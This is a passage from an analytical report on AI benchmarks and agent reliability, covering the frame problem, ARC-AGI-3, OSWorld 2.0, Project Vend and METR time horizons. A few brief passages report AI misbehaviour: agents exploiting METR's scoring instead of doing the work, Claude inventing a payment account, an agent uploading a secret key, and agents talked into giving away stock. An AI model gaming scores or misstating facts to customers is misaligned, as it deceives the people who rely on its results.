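Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger kind of distraction in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They assembled 1,145 requests that are impossible as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-powered car at a petrol station. They filled the requests with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5 per cent and MiniMax-M2.7 8.8 per cent.

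These scores don't indicate how often models would fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that a strong model had already failed and made the others harder. The models also passed less often when a request contained more numbers. That is some evidence that the numbers distract them, but requests with more numbers may be harder in other ways.

In many cases the models noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this with 44 per cent of the requests and refused with an explanation in only 27 per cent. Wu and colleagues put its rate of going ahead after noticing at 86.2 per cent, but they exclude the cases in which it noticed and refused. With those included, the rate is about 60 per cent. This is a serious weakness, but it differs from failing to find a relevant fact, because a person who points out that the spoon has holes and then works out how many trips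 it will take has found the fact and ignored it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the wording of the task suppresses it. Their main evidence is that four models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time when asked again without the misleading task. However, they asked again only about requests where the model had already noticed the problem, so the models could be expected to have the knowledge. They did not retest the requests where the model noticed nothing, which made up 31 per cent of those given to Claude Opus 4.7. CORE-100 provides some evidence about such cases, since models usually chose correctly when the researchers stated the fact, but the models did not have to supply the fact themselves.

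Even the particular numbers in a problem can affect whether a model answers correctly, when they shouldn't. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem called Alice in Wonderland. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister, which the problem doesn't state. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

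Changing N and M to other small numbers doesn't make the problem harder for a person. But a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly in nearly all of 60 trials with one pair of numbers and in almost none of 60 trials with another. The researchers also asked models how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, and the models got this right whatever the numbers were. So they could count Alice as a girl but often failed to count her as a sister.

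Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better, but their results also varied strongly with the numbers. The article appeared in January 2026, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about newer reasoning models. Its method is still useful because anyone can choose new numbers and see whether the score changes.

### Trick wording and human scores

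Somebody who asks whether to walk or drive usually has a real choice. A listener who assumes this may suppose that the car is already at the car wash, or that the speaker only wants to buy shampoo for it. Sperber and Wilson observed that hearers expect a speaker to mention what matters, and this speaker mentioned the distance. These normally sensible expectations can therefore mislead a person or model answering the question. Li and colleagues seem to have dropped their own car wash question from CORE-100, judging by the question's identifier, because it failed their checks with human raters.

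Trick questions can still reveal a real weakness, since a user may mislead a model by accident. But we cannot use them to estimate how common the weakness is, because log files and inboxes contain plenty of irrelevant material but hardly any that is meant to suggest a wrong answer.

It is also hard to say how well people do on such tests. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions that are supposed to be trivial for people, such as whether to google troubleshooting steps when the internet is down. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3 per cent right, and GPT-4o got 39.7. But Tang had no formal human baseline. On three of the questions, no model ever gave a correct answer, and without people's answers we cannot tell whether those questions are hard for machines or just badly written.

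Extended thinking raised the overall scores of two models by about 3 points. It seemed to lower their scores in some categories, which Tang attributes to overthinking, but the evidence for this is thin. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported total of 300 responses per model and the percentages both fit three runs. With five questions in each category, the largest drop, 26.7 points, would then be a difference of four answers out of 15.

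Nine people who answered some of SimpleBench's 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations averaged 83.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. With so few people, the average is imprecise. If individual scores typically differ from it by 10 points, for example, the true average for people like these could be anywhere from about 76 to 91 per cent, so a model that scores 80 could be above or below the human average. The standard prompt also describes the model as an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer", a hint that people don't get in everyday situations.

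### Answers that models may have learned

*Contamination* means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. The car wash question has been famous since February 2026, so later models may have learned the answer, and models that can search the web can look it up. When Opper put the question to a panel of models again, one answer mentioned the published results and the models that had passed.

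Nezhurina and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, could not solve the Alice problem at all, but did well on all its variations after some training on Alice problems. They also suspect contamination in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested on versions of the problem from before and after its release.

Pairing questions offers some protection against memorisation, because a model that has only memorised "drive to the car wash" will also wrongly recommend driving there for the gift card. Settling the questions before showing them to any model, as Li and colleagues did, is better still. But once such a set is public, it will become less useful as a test, as the Winograd schemas did.

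Newer models have improved on several of these tests, and contamination is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 never got the car wash question right, while Claude Opus 4.6 always did, only days after the question had appeared. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on Wu and colleagues' impossible requests. None of these studies includes the models released in autumn 2026, so their scores may understate what the strongest current models can do.

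### A benchmark named after the frame problem

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the relevance problem directly. The prompt asks the model to act as a city guide and lists ten facts about the city, including that children are playing in the square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and mimosas are in bloom in the park. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to decide which facts affect the route, then revise the route when a path closes and the visitor adds a trip to a museum.

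Oka tested 13 models five times each, counting two versions of one model separately. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 53.6 out of 60, and GPT-4o came second with 47. Several small models scored 10 or less. Oka suggests that some models may be gaining the ability to give meaningful and stable responses to the frame problem.

The test provides little evidence about whether models use relevant facts that nobody states, because Oka selected ten facts from everything one could know about a city and told the model that some of them might matter. Even Dennett's R2D1 could have examined ten facts and still got the battery out in time. The test does show that the better models can pick out the relevant facts from a short list and adjust a plan, which the smallest ones could not.

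The marking is another problem, because GPT-4o gave all the scores, including those for its own answers. Numbers replaced the models' names, but GPT-4o could still have given higher scores to answers written in its own style. The criteria, such as "adaptability and flexibility", also leave a lot of room for judgement. No person marked the same answers as a check, though Oka plans to use human raters in future work.

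Li and colleagues found that a model can mark answers badly even when each question has a definite right answer. They had GPT-5.4 mark answers to their paired questions and told it the hidden fact for each pair. GPT-5.4 applied this fact even to the versions where the fact no longer mattered, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 cases.

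### What a fair test would need

The tests so far suggest how to design better ones. Questions should come in pairs, with the fact relevant in one version and irrelevant in the other, because otherwise a model that is merely cautious can seem to have noticed the fact. Researchers should draw the situations from ordinary life without first checking which ones models get wrong. They should also keep the questions private or generate new ones, ask each several times, and score the model's choice rather than its explanation. People who had no part in selecting the questions should take the same test, with the same information and enough time.

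Even CORE-100 leaves out much of the relevance problem, because its questions are so short. Each one presents the model with a single decision, and nearly all the text concerns that decision. The model has to supply one missing fact, but it doesn't have to find that fact among thousands of others or detect without prompting that a decision is needed.

A harder test could give a model 200 emails and ask it to plan someone's Saturday, including a trip to the car wash. In one version, the person's brother mentions in an email from the week before that he left the lights on overnight in the person's car, so a good plan would allow for a flat battery. In the other version, he left them on in his own car, and a plan that included jump leads would lose marks. The request would not mention the battery or warn that anything might be wrong. This would still be a written test, so the model would not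 find out whether the car starts.

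## Do current systems cope with unfamiliar and changing environments?

An agent that acts can find out whether the car starts, and can change its plan if it doesn't. It can therefore learn facts that a written test never provides, but it also has to cope with changes that nobody tells it about. By autumn 2026, the best agents could work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, but they completed fewer than half of a set of long office tasks in which the relevant facts were scattered and sometimes changed.

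### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced 135 small computer games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. In later levels, players must combine what they learned in earlier ones.

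A player of these games has to discover what each action changes. Reiter's successor state axioms and formal planners need this information in advance, so the games are a good test of whether an agent can work it out for itself.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the agent finishes it in *a* actions, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, so an agent that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that finishes only the first, as efficiently as people do, gets 1/15 of the total. An agent that did this in four of the 55 games used to test commercial models, and scored nothing in the rest, would get about 0.5 per cent overall.

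The best model was roughly at that level when the test came out in March 2026. The table shows the best scores since then, all from ARC Prize's standard setup.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Before Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from a revised table. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37 per cent.

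The foundation claims that humans can solve all the games, but a game qualified if as few as two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### What the agent gets to remember

A *harness* is the software that passes a model its input and carries out the actions it chooses. ARC Prize's Standard harness deletes the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only its reply, in which the model can leave notes for itself. The version that OpenAI examined also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 40 frames.

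OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could at first see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI then let it keep its reasoning and turned on *compaction*, which summarises old context instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

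OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra with both features itself, in what it calls the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
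| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. The headline is only half right, though, because the score also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's own test and scored 38.3 per cent on the easier games, so the adapter doesn't produce a score near 100 with every model.

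The gap is probably related to when Astra has to choose what to remember. With the Standard harness, it has to decide at every move what to write down, before it knows what will matter. If its notes leave out that a wall disappears when the player touches a blue square, it may have to discover this again 50 moves later. With the adapter, it can put off the decision until the context fills up, when it knows more about the game. This probably also explains why extra reasoning helps so much in one column and hardly at all in the other, since with the Standard harness much of the reasoning goes into reconstructing what the model had already worked out.

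Part of the gap probably reflects Astra's lack of practice at writing notes that must stand on their own, rather than poor selection, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained. A person who suddenly lost her short-term memory would also write poor notes at first. Compaction is also a form of selection, and the scores near 100 show that it kept what these games required. How it did so is hard to study because ARC Prize cannot see the retained reasoning.

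A harness can also add its designers' intelligence to the model's. In early tests, ARC Prize used a harness that researchers at Duke University had built with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another, because the researchers' strategies suited only the first game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, therefore objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Letting a model keep its own reasoning is one such setting.

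### Writing the list oneself

ARC Prize's analysis of the games shows that Astra invented a compact shorthand for noting where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained in its plan. In one game it recorded a sequence of mechanisms to extend and retract, with the target length of each. In another it logged the turn number, the player's position, which way the player was facing and whether it was carrying anything. These are fluents that Astra identified without being given a list.

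In a separate setup that allowed Astra to run code, it wrote one program to find routes through a maze with guards and moving patrols, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth compared its predictions with what it then observed. In effect, Astra built its own explicit world model. The fourth program matters most, because a reasoner finds out that its list of effects is incomplete by checking predictions against observations.

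With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person, and concedes that this was wrong. The highest-scoring run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

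It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were. The private games differ from the public ones by design, but companies can train models on thousands of similar puzzles now that the format is known. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on this, in which Claude Opus 5 played a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The developer of Witness thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games. The evidence comes from one person's test of one model, and nothing comparable is available for Astra, whose lead is much larger.

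Even a new game of this kind is closed in the sense that matters for the frame problem. ARC Prize writes that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". The grid changes only when the player acts, so an agent can think for an hour without its situation getting worse. Almost everything that could matter is in the grid's 4,096 cells, and the designers knew all the rules even though the player did not. The results are strong evidence that a learned system can quickly discover the rules of such a game, but an open-ended environment such as a kitchen has no complete list of rules to discover.

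### Long tasks on a computer

Office work is more open-ended, because the relevant facts are mixed with many irrelevant ones and some arrive late. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gave agents 108 tasks on a full desktop with 31 replica websites, including email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To claim travel expenses, for instance, the agent has to find the rules in a guide, the amounts in receipts and bank records, and the employee's details in an old report. An email that changes the claim may arrive while the agent is filling in the form.

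A program checks the result of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. *Full completion*, the score in Epoch AI's chart, is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. The *partial score* is the average share of the available points. The first two rows below come from the original study, and the others come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark.

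| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower run | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Opus 4.8 still earned about 43 per cent of the points on average on the tasks it failed to complete, and Opus 5 earned about 60 per cent in its better run. Whether a partial result is useful depends on the task. A mostly finished slide show may be useful, but an expense claim with the wrong account code is sent back.

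Snorkel AI doesn't explain why two runs of Opus 5 at maximum effort differ by 13 points. The runs may have used different versions of the benchmark. Steel, a site that tracks public results, warns that the June and August versions have different tasks and grading. For GPT-6 Astra, it lists no figure for full completion, only a partial score of 72.6 per cent that OpenAI measured on a subset of the August version. Anthropic reports 41.7 per cent full completion for Claude Fable 5.1, but on tasks it had modified. Nobody can rank the newest models from these numbers, though all of them are well above June's record of 20.6 per cent.

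The original study, which used the earlier models, also looked at why agents failed. Only some of the failures have to do with relevance. A useful test is to ask what would have put each one right:

| What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|
| A pop-up moved between the screenshot and the click, so the agent missed its close button | Faster perception and action |
| An agent read an engineering drawing and built a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry | More skill with the software |
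| Exact expense details got lost on the way from one application to another | Better memory |
| A chat message changed the purchasing rules, and the agent kept to the old ones | Someone pointing out the message |
| An agent uploaded a project together with a file that contained a secret access key | Someone asking what else was in the folder |

The last two are failures of relevance, because the agent could have obtained the fact and acted on it. In the access key case, the agent made almost exactly R1's mistake when it moved the project without considering what would move with it.

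Another case looks similar, but here the agent had found the relevant fact and went ahead regardless, like the models that noticed the holes in the spoon. It noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

Agents did worst when they had to infer facts that the instructions left out, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or respond to changes. These categories mix relevance with memory, so we can't determine from the study what share of failures comes from each. The agents also seldom looked for their own mistakes, with recovery and repair taking up less than 7 per cent of their activity. If Dennett was right that people stay out of trouble largely by checking their progress, this is an important difference between people and these agents.

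The agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of the models in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. But only 11 per cent of the tasks that people can do within half an hour were easy for the agents. The others were often harder because a moving window or a video required quick or continuous perception.

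### Claude runs a shop

The benchmark's tasks end after a few hours, and the customers in them are programs. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers on the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Claude could search the web, and it was given a way to keep notes because the full history would not fit into its context window.

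Anthropic described the results that June in *Project Vend*. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The steepest loss came after an employee asked for a tungsten cube, and Claude enthusiastically bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while, it also told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

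Claude persisted in some of these mistakes even after someone had pointed out the relevant fact. It charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero and kept the price after a customer told it that employees could get one free from a fridge nearby. It also gave Anthropic's employees a discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claude agreed and announced an end to discounts, but within days it was offering them again. In both cases Claude failed to keep acting on a relevant fact, rather than to identify one. Acting on it consistently takes memory and some ability to refuse polite customers.

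In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and gave them better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to new procedures that required the shopkeeper to look up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

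A checklist like this works because its writers knew from the first phase what the agent tended to overlook, so it does not help with new kinds of request. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price, and the agents were keen until somebody mentioned that US law has banned onion futures trading since 1958. When *The Wall Street Journal* had a version of the shop in its newsroom that winter, reporters talked the agent into giving away most of its stock, including a games console, and the shop lost more than $1,000. Those customers were trying to mislead the agent, so the episode is better evidence about manipulation than about everyday shopkeeping.

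Andon Labs also runs a simulated shop, Vending-Bench, which is good for comparing models because many can face the same conditions. In its second version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average in early 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, though this is a calculation and not the result of a person playing. More reasoning does not always improve performance on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best at high effort, not at the maximum. The simulation's programmers had to decide in advance which events could affect sales, so it would include something like the free drinks in the next fridge only if they thought of it.

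### Homes and streets

Robots have to perceive the relevant facts before they can use them. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence had a two-armed robot tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, and it could keep tidying for 10 to 15 minutes. Its training combined recordings from about 100 homes with data from other robots and from the web. The robot did better in new homes when its training included more homes, and with about 100 it did roughly as well as a version that had trained in the test homes.

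The company lists several remaining problems. Some drawers had unfamiliar handles or were physically hard to open. The robot's arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. The robot also sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away, because it kept choosing the wrong next step. Only this last problem comes close to a failure to judge what is relevant, and it could equally be poor memory of what the robot had just done.

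The robot's difficulties with handles and hidden spills fit the narrower version of Dreyfus's view, that grip and movement are the hardest things to learn from text. But its success in unfamiliar homes counts against the idea that only something with human needs and a human upbringing can see that a plate belongs in the sink. These results date from April 2025, and newer robots are probably better. They also come from the developer, and tidying for a quarter of an hour is much easier than working in a home for a year. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in late 2025, it planned to have people operate the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned.

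Driverless cars have operated far more in open environments. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Cars run by Waymo, the largest operator, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars can handle dark traffic lights, which they treat as four-way stops, and that they passed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm its decision. With so many lights out at once, the requests came faster than people could answer them, and the cars waited.

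Someone driving home that evening would have noticed after two or three junctions that the whole district had no power, and would not have been surprised by the next dark traffic light. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts in the area so that they could proceed with less hesitation. The cars had therefore lacked information about the city rather than about the junction. Asking for help is a sensible policy when problems are rare and unconnected, but the designers had overlooked that a power cut can cause many cars to need help at once.

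In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 people were on duty at any time to assist some 3,000 cars. These assistants answer the cars' questions and suggest routes, but they don't steer. If each assistant deals with one car at a time, only about 2 per cent of the fleet can get help at any moment. So the cars must handle nearly all of their driving alone, which is impressive in city traffic. The service also depends on unusual situations remaining rare.

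### Learning after deployment

After the power cut, Waymo's engineers had to work out what the cars had lacked and send them new software, whereas a human driver caught in the same jam learned from it that evening. Most deployed AI systems depend on people in the same way. When something unexpected happens, people decide what it means, and a later version of the system behaves differently.

*Continual learning* is the attempt to build systems that keep learning from their own experience. The direct method is to keep adjusting the network's weights, which causes two known problems. New learning can overwrite old skills, and a network that trains for long enough may lose much of its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained networks on 2,000 successive tasks, each of which involved telling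 two kinds of image apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent at the end, about the same as a much simpler network. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented the decline.

The alternative is to leave the weights alone and store what the agent learns as text. This worked well in Astra's games over hundreds of moves but badly in the shop over a month, although the shop used a much older model.

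Some researchers doubt that either training once or taking notes will be enough. In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent, so no agent can represent everything useful to know. They argue that faster computers do not change this, because the world contains other agents whose computers also get faster, and because better sensors reveal more detail to track. The best an agent can do is learn what matters in its present surroundings and forget what no longer does. A system that keeps adapting can therefore do better than one with a fixed solution, even if the world's basic laws never change. A taxi driver who moves to another city, for example, needs to learn its one-way streets and can forget those of the old city.

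This is a hypothesis about which methods will succeed, and large models with fixed weights are evidence against its stronger forms. The way eggs break doesn't change from year to year, so a model that has learned it once can use it in any kitchen. The hypothesis is more plausible for particular facts, such as which cup belongs to the baby or which streets have no power. There are too many of these to learn beforehand or write down, and they keep changing.

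It also explains why success in a small world doesn't simply carry over to a large one. A summary of an ARC-AGI-3 game can in principle contain every rule and the position of every object, though its writer may still miss something. An agent summarising a household has to leave out nearly everything, including facts that will turn out to matter. How well it copes then depends on whether it can notice that something is missing and go back to look, as a driver does when the third traffic light is dark.

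## How reliable can agents with real powers be expected to be?

If an agent overlooks something in a written plan, a person can still correct the plan, but if the agent can spend money, change a database or move a robot arm, its mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. An error rate that is only annoying in a chat window can be too high for such an agent. By late 2026, agents could finish many tasks that take a skilled person several hours. But nobody had shown that they get even short tasks right 99 per cent of the time across a wide range of work, and inside AI companies they did worse than benchmark scores suggested.

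### Errors over many steps

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job. If the errors are independent, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To finish 99 per cent of such jobs, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

Real errors cluster on particular tasks rather than occurring independently. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, runs each agent several times on every task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3 per cent of the time.

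For the same number of errors, an agent completes more jobs when the errors cluster in a few of them. An agent that makes 100 errors in 100 jobs of 100 steps each will still complete 90 jobs if all the errors fall in the other ten. But retrying the failed ten won't help much, and neither will having a copy of the same model check the work, because it will probably overlook the same thing. Clustering is also a problem when many copies work at once, because they can fail together, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

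Agents can also recover from some errors. If an agent makes an error on one step in 100 but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90 per cent. Agents have become better at recovering. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 had done so in only 2.

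An agent can repair only the mistakes it notices, though, and often nothing signals that it has overlooked a fact. A program with a typing error crashes with an error message, but R1 got no signal that it was pulling the bomb out along with the battery. Kwa and colleagues describe agents that knew an available file explained how to use a piece of software, but opened the file only after a guess had failed. This habit does little harm when a wrong guess produces an error message, but a great deal when the guess deletes something.

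*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, treats the ability to recover as part of the reliability of any agent that acts on the outside world. It adds that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so two agents with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*: the length of task, timed on skilled people, at which METR expects an agent to succeed at a given rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR obtains the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's results:

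p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon.

The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. In the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, it was between a quarter and a sixth as long. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent, or about a tenth as long.

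Part of this gap comes from the curve fitted to the results. In a March note, METR (2026) counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve had to be flatter to fit those failures. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent ones by up to 100 per cent. At those extremes, Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon would be a little over three times its 80 per cent horizon, rather than ten times.

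Even four successes out of five would be a poor record for someone who handles payments. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimates that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Extending the curve to such rates gives a worthless answer, because the result depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. For example, Opus 4.6's two horizons would put its 99 per cent horizon at about 19 seconds.

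To measure a 99 per cent horizon properly, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, and its whole suite has 228. Almost all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If two in every hundred were impossible by mistake, a perfect agent would score 98 per cent, and METR would have to give every model a 99 per cent horizon of zero. The tasks have to be varied because the suite might otherwise leave out kinds of task that the agent would fail in use. In an open-ended environment nobody can list those kinds in advance, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt.

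METR also warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Even after it expanded the suite in January, there were only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most of the longer ones have estimated rather than measured human times (METR, 2026). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Agents also sometimes exploit the scoring instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes illegitimate.

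The rate of progress is easier to establish than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler’s (2026) reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the same proportional increase in horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a model can make the tenfold increase from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

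### Messier tasks

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program scores the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 features that make real work messier, such as novelty, a changing environment, limited resources, and the chance of making an irreversible mistake. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points.

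The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and never more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The suite thus contains little of what makes an environment open-ended. Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they expected models to struggle with them, which may exaggerate the effect of messiness on reliability. Messiness made agents less reliable, but on tasks of less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and May 2025 among messier and tidier tasks alike.

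Data from real work are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks inside the company. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring a model's training but only 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models.

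In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used company data to estimate 80 per cent horizons on real tasks, meaning the length of task that AI completes successfully 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Extrapolating METR's results would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

Much of this gap may come from differences in who is timed. METR mostly times people who are new to a project, and in a small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. Even a factor of 18 would leave real tasks about twice as hard as predicted, and messiness could account for the remaining difference. Naam's figure for OpenAI is rough because he adjusted it for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

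METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to check whether a model focused on the right things.

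### Whether an agent succeeds every time

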